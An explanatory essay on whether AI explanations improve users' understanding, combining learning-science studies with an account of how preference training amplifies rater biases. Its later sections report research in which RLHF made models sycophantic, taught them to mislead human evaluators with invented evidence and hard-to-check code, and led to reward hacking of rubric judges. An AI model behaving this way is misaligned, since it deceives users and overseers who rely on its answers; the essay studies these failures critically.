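# Adapting AI explanations to what the user actually understands

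## What it means for an explanation to help

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. People often use it to have things explained. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that practical guidance was one of the three most common topics of ChatGPT messages. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for more than 260 million messages a day, about a tenth of the total.

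A good tutor works out what a learner knows, does not know and wrongly believes about a topic (researchers call this the learner state), then chooses words and examples to suit. This skill depends partly on pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowledge of how beginners misunderstand a particular topic and which explanations correct them. Whether an AI assistant adapts in a similar way depends on its training, which is based largely on people's judgements of which responses are better. That works for explanations only if people can tell which ones helped them, and "helped" can mean several things.

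### A positive test result

Suppose a user tests positive for a disease and believes they have a 99% chance of being ill because the test is "99% accurate". The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test is positive for 99% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and almost certainly tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. Only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, so the user's chance of being ill is about 2%.

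The user has mixed up two numbers that sound alike. The 99% is the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive. The user wants the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who are ill, which depends heavily on how rare the disease is. Doctors make the same kind of mistake. Science News reported in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (2014) that Harvard researchers asked 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students a nearly identical question. Fourteen gave the right answer of 2%, and the most common answer was 95%, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Norman Fenton's *Did the Doctor make the correct medical diagnosis?* describes a group of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School in which 11 got it right and the average answer was 56%.

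Now imagine two replies to the user. One introduces Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It defines D as having the disease and + as testing positive, and sets out the calculation:

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) P(D) / ( P(+ | D) P(D) + P(+ | not D) P(not D) )

= 0.99 × 0.001 / ( 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999 ) ≈ 0.019

The reply ends with a sentence about base rates. All of it is correct, and it reads as though someone who knows the subject wrote it. But the user's problem is that they treat P(+ | D) and P(D | +) as the same thing, and they can follow all of the arithmetic and still be confused.

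The other reply starts from the user's mistake. It explains that 99% is the share of ill people who test positive, while the user wants to know the share of people testing positive who are ill. Then it counts 1,000 people, as above, without using symbols.

A new case that the user works out alone shows which reply worked. Suppose the test is the same, but 1 person in 100 is ill. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive. So 99 of 594 positive results are real, or about 17%. A user who answers 99% still has the original misconception, and one who answers 2% has memorised a number. A user who reasons that the disease is ten times as common, so the chance must be ten times as high, gets close with an answer near 20%, but ignores the extra true positives in the total.

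There is decent evidence for the counting half of the second reply. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two problems of this type before any training. About a third solved the one stated in percentages, and 68% solved the one stated in counts. The problems also had different stories (one about a choir, the other about poisonous mushrooms), so the notation may not account for the whole gap. Counts also don't work for everybody. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% found the right answer from counts, compared with 22% from odds and likelihood ratios, which express the same information. Neither study tested the other half of the reply, which is to find the particular user's error and answer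 it.

### Four meanings of "helpful"

Either reply could count as the more helpful one, depending on what one checks.

| What "helpful" means | How to find out | In the medical case |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes the reply | Ask for a rating, or a choice between two replies | The user picks one over the other |
| The user finishes the task with it | Check the result while the reply is at hand | The user gives 2% for this test |
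| The user feels they understand | Ask them | The user reports that it now makes sense |
| The user can later use the idea unaided | Set a new case with the reply gone | The user works out 17% |

Liking a reply and feeling that one understands are both forms of perceived helpfulness, which is how useful a person says or thinks a response is. The other two meanings are forms of measured helpfulness, which is how much better a person does on a task or test because of the response. Either reply is enough to finish the task here because both contain the answer, but a bare "about 2%" would also be enough. Only the last meaning involves a learning gain, which is an increase in what the person can do unaided after the explanation compared with before it.

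These distinctions matter because the four do not always go together. An experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows that people can be equally satisfied with explanations that teach them different amounts. In the experiment, 189 Americans chose the ages at which hypothetical people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice decisions, one group read a real reason, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, which restated that the best age was the best age, and a third group got no explanation. Everyone then made ten more decisions without help. The people who had read real reasons were off by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given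 none. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

Participants earned more bonus money for accuracy with real reasons than with no explanation, but the difference in average error was not significant. Those who felt that the practice had prepared them well also made smaller errors, so their opinions were somewhat informative. But they took the survey after the test, when they had already seen their error on every case. Someone choosing between two explanations would not have those scores.

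People can also mistake convenience for help with learning. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants wrote checks for software with either a general-purpose AI or a tool that gave guidance but left the writing to them. They rated the general-purpose AI as more helpful, although their checks did not cover a statistically significantly larger share of the specification when they used it. The researchers suspect that the ratings reflected how easily participants could finish the immediate task. The study lasted a single session, so it does not show which group learned more. Learners sometimes notice the difference. Those in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) thought their assistant was good for the immediate task but weaker for preparing for a later exam.

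Feeling that one understands is the easiest of the four to mistake for actual understanding, and researchers often measure it because they only need a questionnaire. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reported understanding an AI system's decisions better, and trusted the system more, when a language model had added written explanations to the charts, but that doesn't mean they did understand the decisions better. In some settings, convincing explanations can do harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better an explanation convinced users that an AI's answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

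### Performance and learning

Psychologists made a closely related distinction long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what can be observed during or right after instruction, and learning as relatively permanent changes that help people remember and use the material later. Either can occur without the other. In a classic experiment from 1930, rats wandered a maze for ten days without reward and showed little sign of knowing it. Once the experimenters put food at the end, the rats' errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along.

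The opposite case, where performance looks good but little learning follows, matters more for explanations. In one study that Soderstrom and Bjork review, participants practised tracking a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later they did worse than those who had practised unguided, and no better than people who had only watched. Similarly, people who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it, but they recalled less after two days and after a week.

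Using a joystick is very different from understanding Bayes' theorem, but an on-screen explanation is also a kind of guidance, and readers can rely on it for as long as it is there. Students in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) valued fully automatic lecture notes for their clear structure but felt disengaged while using them.

*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a trial directly relevant to the medical example. It randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to one of two 15-minute videos about interpreting screening tests. One video taught them to put the numbers into the formula, and the other taught them to turn percentages into counts of people on a tree diagram. Immediately afterwards, the two groups got 86% and 87% of answers right. A month later there was still no significant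 difference overall. But among students who had never had a class on the subject, those who had learned to count people got 75% right and those who had learned the formula got 59%. On problems with the same structure outside medicine, such as spotting faulty tax returns, the figures were 83% and 66%. For these students, a quiz at the end of the session would have shown no difference between the two explanations.

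This result comes from a subgroup of 94 students, not all of whom came back, and they took the later test at home without supervision. The formula video also used a table of counts to show where the formula comes from, so the two videos differed less than the two imagined replies do. The advantage went the other way for students who had taken a class before and had already solved both opening problems. A month later, those who saw the formula video got 85% right, against 77% for those who saw the tree diagrams.

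### What preference training rewards

A language model first learns to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect requests, have the model write two or more responses to each, and ask people which response they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give any response a score that predicts people's preferences. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Sometimes developers have a language model, called an LLM judge, compare the responses instead of people. This procedure is called preference training, and the difficulty it poses for explanations can be understood without the mathematics behind it.

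People usually choose between responses right after reading them. By then they know whether they like a response and feel they understand it, and they may have some idea whether it would get a task done. They don't yet know whether they could solve a new case next week, so that cannot affect the choice, the score or the training. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* that the standard method "assumes users accurately select what helps them". By help they mean solving a problem correctly and quickly with the response at hand. This is less than learning, but they still had to watch people work through problems to measure it.

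If raters tend to prefer the reply with the formula because it looks expert, preference training pushes the assistant towards formulas, even for users who cannot read them. Raters could just as well prefer the reply that counts people, in which case training teaches the assistant a good way to explain even though no one has measured learning. The central question is whether, and how often, preference training rewards impressive explanations over ones that improve understanding.

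For some requests, it hardly matters whether the user understands the explanation. A user who only wants to know how worried to be needs little more than the 2%. But understanding matters a good deal to people who rely on assistants to learn things, because they are badly placed to notice when an explanation has failed. Someone who still confuses the two percentages will see nothing wrong with 99%. Kim and colleagues warn that when physicians overestimate what a positive result means, the people they test may suffer needless distress and pay for unnecessary care.

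Research on AI tutors has so far done little to settle the question. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring systems built on language models. Researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way in 77 of them. Ten studies measured whether people learned anything, and one of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

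## Why people misjudge how much an explanation taught them

People who choose between explanations before trying a new problem have to estimate how much each one taught them. They go by what they noticed while reading, such as how easy the text was to follow, how confident it sounded, how long and technical it was, and how familiar the subject felt. Psychologists call these metacognitive cues, because metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking.

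People who overestimate what they learned from every explanation by the same amount will still pick the better of two. Their choice goes wrong when one explanation raises their estimate without teaching them more, for instance because it is smoother or has more jargon. So showing that preference training rewards the wrong explanations requires evidence that overconfidence varies with the explanation, not just that people are overconfident.

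### Ease and confidence

Ease is a reasonable sign of good teaching, which is often easy to follow, but a teacher can make a lesson smoother without teaching more. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent or a disfluent lecturer. The disfluent lecturer avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. Students thought they would remember less from the disfluent lecturer, but they recalled just as much.

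The lecturers differed in both ease and apparent confidence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also tested only speech, though a confident tone in writing may work similarly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people overestimate their understanding more when they believe a source knows more than it does. However, AI assistants usually write fluently and sound confident, so two responses to the same question probably differ less in these respects than the two lecturers did.

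Deslauriers and colleagues found that students could feel they had learned more when they had actually learned less. They randomly split 149 introductory physics students at Harvard between two rooms for two classes late in the term, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In one room, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solution. The rooms swapped methods for the second topic, and both used the same slides and handouts. At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned, then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The researcher who wrote the test had not seen the teaching materials.

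Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, about enough to lift an average student above two-thirds of the class. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower, and they were keener to have all their physics classes taught like the lectures.

Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Across the whole sample, students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. Once the analysis included this opinion, whether the class was active or passive no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the opinion as a measure of fluency, because interviewees took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth.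 That reading is generous, because asking whether an instructor teaches effectively is close to asking whether one learned anything.

Students seem to feel the same way about whole courses. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot. This was an association in survey data, so other differences between the classes could have contributed.

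Everyone in the Harvard experiment eventually got the same explanations, and only the effort beforehand differed. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant is choosing whether to explain at once or first ask the user to try something. If raters react as the physics students did, they will give lower ratings to the assistant that asks first, even when its users learn more.

### Length and technical detail

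People also tend to prefer explanations that contain more. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier studies in which people preferred longer explanations, ones with more causes, and ones that added an empty label for the thing being explained. In the medical example, a reply might add that the user's mistake is called "base-rate neglect", which gives the user a term to look up but doesn't explain why 99% is wrong.

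Preferring longer explanations is a reasonable rule of thumb, because extra text often adds information. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of extra text that adds none. Participants read about psychological phenomena and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the phenomenon. Both kinds came either with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning.

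Mentioning brain scans can make a circular explanation sound like a discovery. The made-up explanation "People misjudge test results because they get the probabilities wrong" is circular. It is still circular when rewritten as "Brain scans show that frontal lobe activity makes people misjudge test results because they get the probabilities wrong."

In Weisberg and colleagues' first study, 81 novices found bad explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the effect as occurring in people without advanced training. This matters because the people who most need an explanation are usually beginners. Weisberg and colleagues measured satisfaction but did not test learning. However, a circular explanation teaches nothing, so the higher ratings must have come from something other than learning. The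 retirement experiment by Shymanski and colleagues is consistent with this, since participants were as satisfied with empty explanations as with real ones.

Some kinds of scientific decoration may not impress people. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little support for the common claim that pictures of brains are especially persuasive. It re-examined the two widely cited studies behind the claim, along with newer research. One of the two studies, by Weisberg and colleagues, used only text.

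### Familiarity and the illusion of explanatory depth

Most people have used a zip thousands of times and feel they know how it works. When they try to explain how the slider joins the teeth, many find they can't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how one part acts on the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Using several versions of this method, Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding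 lower after they tried to explain than before. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks how it works, but wants to know which buttons to press and has no interest in radio waves. Because the same words cover both kinds of knowledge, a person who can operate something may conclude that they understand its mechanism. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake with natural phenomena, in which people assume that they understand the cause of something because they understand what they can observe.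 Easy access to information may add to the problem, since according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe that they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

The illusion of explanatory depth is mainly evidence that people overrate their understanding. On its own, it is weak evidence about which of two explanations they would choose. People rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, which may be partly because they discover particular gaps and partly because they lose confidence in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. A general loss of confidence would make people more modest without helping them recognize which explanation had taught them something.

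### Learning with an AI assistant

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, adapted this method to test whether getting an explanation from a chatbot makes the illusion larger. They used ChatGPT-4.5 to prepare explanations for four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work, and randomly divided 102 university students into three groups. The first group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts. The second read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and the third got no material. All the students then rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

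Ratings fell the most among the students who had used the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, their ratings dropped 0.54 points more than the readers' and 0.90 points more than those of the students with no material. The study's preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, reports that the chatbot users also wrote less accurate explanations than the readers did. According to El Ciudadano's *Engaging with ChatGPT May Enhance Learning Illusions in University Students* (2026), two independent assessors scored the explanations from 1 to 4, giving the chatbot users an average of 2.47, the readers 2.75 and the students with no material 1.8. The chatbot users wrote about 44 words per answer, and the readers about 60.

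Some news coverage claimed more than these results support. In November 2026, El Día's *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento* reported that the chatbot users were more confident in their knowledge but did worse. The study's main result is a drop between two ratings, which can be large because the first was high or the second was low. Students who had just written a short, weak explanation had good reason to give a low second rating. The chatbot users also did far better than the students with no material, and El Día adds that the study doesn't conclude that ChatGPT is bad for learning.

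Even so, the chatbot users and the readers saw the same texts, so the quality of the explanations can't account for the difference between the two groups. Perhaps students read less carefully when a chatbot gives them an answer. That would fit another finding, that the readers' explanations stayed closer to the original texts.

Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea compared how much 88 university students felt they had learned with their measured learning. They divided studying into understanding a concept, solving problems and reviewing the answers, and randomly assigned each student to use the language model GPT-4o at one of these stages. According to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it to understand the concept.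 But among the students who used it to solve problems, those who relied on it more heavily tended to score lower, feel that they had learned more and be more satisfied.

The researchers think that heavy users accepted the AI's answers without working through them, and that the tidy presentation made them feel they had understood. This is plausible, but the experiment assigned students to stages, not to levels of reliance. Weaker students may rely on an AI more, and they would probably have scored lower than others even without it. They may also be worse at judging their own learning. Under either explanation, a developer who collected ratings from this group would have received the highest ratings from some of the students who learned least.

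People also misjudge how well they are doing while they still have the AI's help. In a study from Aalto University in Finland, participants used ChatGPT to answer logic questions like those in the admission test for American law schools. They did better than people working alone, but *The ChatGPT confidence gap* reports that they typically guessed they had got about 17 of 20 questions right when they had got closer to 13. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* adds that their confidence on individual questions was high whether their answers were right or wrong. The study measured performance rather than learning, but the finding about individual questions is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to use people's judgements as training data. A developer could correct for people who always guess four too many, but couldn't tell right answers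 from wrong ones using confidence that is the same for both.

### When feelings of learning are accurate

In the Harvard experiment, feelings of learning matched test scores better among students who already knew more physics. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that novices rely on cues such as fluency because they can't yet judge the substance. If so, raters who know the subject may be better at noticing what an explanation taught them, although they also have less to learn from it.

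More advanced students may react to effort differently. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt that they learned more in active sessions than in lectures, while the physics students felt the opposite. The researchers suggest that people who have finished a degree and a year of medical school may be better at evaluating their own learning. But the medical students' earlier academic performance did not affect the result, so the subject matter or the way the sessions ran could also explain the difference.

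The wording of the question also matters. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop, with 39 students completing the questionnaire. In one version, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own class's data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. The hands-on group knew more and was more confident, but wasn't more satisfied. Of the two questions, only the one about confidence would have identified the better workshop in this small study.

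Testing themselves or trying to explain the material gives people better evidence of what they learned than how the text feels to read. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that explaining works partly by making people notice gaps in their knowledge. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving students an early exam so that they can see how much they are really learning. They also tried warning students in another physics course, where an instructor spent 20 minutes at the start presenting evidence that fluent teaching can mislead. In a survey at the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they now saw active learning as more effective. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the warning contributed, and the survey asked about students' attitudes rather than the accuracy of their judgements.

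An AI tool can also help people judge their own understanding. Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, found that people judged themselves more accurately after studying interactively with ChatGPT than after rereading the passages or reviewing a study guide that ChatGPT had written. Interactive study improved both absolute accuracy (how close people's predictions come to their actual scores) and relative accuracy (how well they can tell the material they understood from the material they didn't). Relative accuracy matters more for someone choosing between explanations. Test scores, however, were no better than after rereading. The chatbot in the Chilean study only returned prepared texts, so students could use it without checking what they knew, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

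## How preference training turns ratings into behaviour

Suppose many raters compare the two replies to the user with the positive test result, and 65% choose the polished reply with Bayes' theorem over the one that counts people. Preference training can turn the raters' modest preference for polish into a stronger one in the assistant.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, shows several versions of the screen that raters use to compare replies. Some allow a tie, while an early one from the AI company Anthropic made raters favour one reply on an eight-point scale. Most developers then keep only a winner and a loser from each pair, so the record is the same whether the rater could hardly tell the replies apart or found the loser useless.

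### From choices to scores

The reward model learns to turn these records into scores. It usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B, and r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged.

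Working backwards from the raters' choices gives the gap between the two medical replies:

r_polished − r_counting = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

A real reward model does this for many pairs at once, adjusting its scores until they predict the choices as well as possible. Lambert points out that the resulting score mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the rater's psychology and the design of the screen. If raters chose the polished reply because it looked expert, the score doesn't record that reason.

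### From scores to behaviour

Developers then adjust the assistant so that it earns higher scores. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, which keeps the assistant from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Training therefore tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the old model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible solution, which in slightly different notation is

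π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y is one possible response. π_old(y | x) and π_new(y | x) are the model's probabilities of giving that response before and after training, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. The function exp raises e to the power in the brackets. Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

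Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same request are compared, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap / β). With a gap of 0.62 and β = 0.1, that factor is exp(6.2), or about 490, so two responses that began equally likely end at odds of about 490 to 1. This equals the raters' odds, 65 to 35, raised to the tenth power.

| Raters who choose the polished reply | Reward gap | Final odds if β = 1 | Final odds if β = 0.1 |
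|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 1.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 1.9 to 1 | 490 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | about a million to 1 |

At β = 1, the assistant would reproduce the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it would almost never give the reply that a third of the raters preferred. Even if the old model had given the counting reply 100 times as often as the polished one, the polished one would end up almost five times as likely. The value 0.1 is realistic, since *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that write educational explanations. Its method skips the separate reward model but uses the same two formulas.

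This calculation simplifies real training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the formula behind it assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, while real reward models learn from limited data and assistants have limited capacity and training time. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. An assistant also has far more than two possible replies, and most of the probability might go to a third that contains both the formula and the count of people, if raters like that even better.

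An assistant also picks up tendencies across many requests. Shapira and colleagues show that mild training makes a trait more common if, on average, the original model's responses with the trait score higher than those without it. They tested this with sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

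They then generated several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others. The same procedure can therefore make a bad habit or a good one more common, depending on the scores. The response to the user who believes 99% depends heavily on which group the question falls into.

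### What the reward leaves out

The reward r(x, y) depends only on the conversation so far and the next response, so it does not depend on what the user learns afterwards.

The rater is often not the learner. A rater who already knows the difference between sensitivity and predictive value can't tell whether a reply would have cleared up a learner's confusion. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters' choices carry over to the people who use the product. Some choices come from users, as when ChatGPT shows two responses side by side. But users also choose before trying a new case, so they too go by how well they feel they have understood.

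Letting learners do the rating could make things worse. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who write their own requests favour responses that match their beliefs. A user who is sure of the 99% might then choose the reply that confirms it.

Rating one response at a time is a particular problem for questions. Suppose the assistant begins by asking, "Out of 1,000 people who take this test, how many do you think are ill?" The user guesses 500, which exposes a mistake about how rare the disease is. The assistant corrects it, and three turns later the user works out the new case alone. The question made this possible, but the reward model scored it before the user replied, so the later success does not raise its score. Raters who react as the physics students did may even prefer a reply that answers at once.

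### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for this training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right and ten minutes to judge a program.

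Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted wrong reading answers 65.1% of the time after training, up from 41.0%. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few simple checks people tried.

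These models were tiny by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the experiment measured whether people could spot errors, not whether they learned anything. Both medical replies are correct, so this failure would not arise there. But the mechanism carries over. Training improves whatever a hurried reader notices and leaves the rest unchanged. Later studies have looked more closely at the raters, the reward models and the LLM judges separately.

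### Raters without settled preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preferences to report, although the formulas assume they do. In one public dataset, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same chatbot reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave the rater no real basis for a preference.

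Inattention doesn't fully explain these inconsistencies, because they remained among raters who had passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably judge clear differences in quality more reliably. They also note that consistency checks can't detect when raters interpret "helpful" differently. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each can apply their own meaning consistently.

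In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for the explanation secretly showed the rejected response instead of the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps. One rater chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then was shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. The missed swaps suggest that many choices between explanations are shallow, though they don't prove that the first choices were arbitrary, especially as people could no longer see the two responses together.

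Random choices weaken a preference without reversing it. If half the raters in the medical example picked at random, the polished reply's share would fall from 65% to 57.5%, and the final odds would fall from 490 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels deliberately swapped. Swapping half the labels removed all information about preferences, yet the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when Wu chose the closest pairs to swap rather than the clearest ones. Two correct explanations that differ only in how well they teach are likely to be a close pair.

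Errors that raters share are harder to remove than random ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could push many raters in the same direction. They calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% produces a reward gap of about 0.12, which more than triples the odds at β = 0.1. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data from raters.

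### Length and formatting

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents style as the most convincing way to understand what preference training changes. It notes that modern models heavily use Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. A reward model can easily detect length and formatting, whether or not they help the reader.

LLM judges can share this preference. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five of them pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these a tie. Llama 3.3 chose the longer version more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12 points. Formatting had a larger effect. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose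 Markdown over plain prose with the same content 73–97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) seems to contradict the result on length. It tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no correlation between the difference in response length and the verdict. Since the judges overlap, the disagreement probably comes from the method. Norman and colleagues used an existing set of responses that differed in many ways, while Soumik changed the length and tried to keep everything else the same. Padding may sway a judge mainly when neither response is clearly better.

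*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one, but only 49.5% when it was the concise one. A newer model showed the opposite pattern, picking the correct solution 71.0% of the time when it was wordy and 84.9% when it was concise. A developer who assumes that reward models always favour length could now be correcting in the wrong direction.

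There is less evidence about explanations written for students. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare explanations of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology and law. It chose a wordy model's explanations over a more concise model's in 69% of comparisons, although the concise model's explanations gave better logical support for the right answer, according to an automatic measure. The researchers interpreted this as a bias towards length. But an explanation can score well on that measure by doing little more than repeating the answer, and no students took part, so GPT-4o-mini's choices may sometimes have been right.

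Penalising length does not necessarily solve the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for long responses, a small model wrote shorter ones, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The pressure to score well had shifted from length to a confident tone, which is no better a sign of good teaching.

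### Better raters, rubrics and checkable answers

Developers could try to improve the training signal by training raters properly, replacing overall impressions with a list of criteria, or rewarding only what they can verify.

Careful raters help less than one might expect. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and paid them more for correct judgements, but the evaluators still made more mistakes after the models were trained. The reward model behind the 24.1-point rise was trained on judgements from people who had been told to do their best and had no time limit. Raters could at least be instructed to consider whether a beginner would follow the explanation, though they would still have to guess.

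A rubric is a list of criteria that makes the standard explicit. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. With a weak judge, the models increasingly earned credit that three stronger LLM judges unanimously rejected. In medicine, the rejected share of newly earned credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

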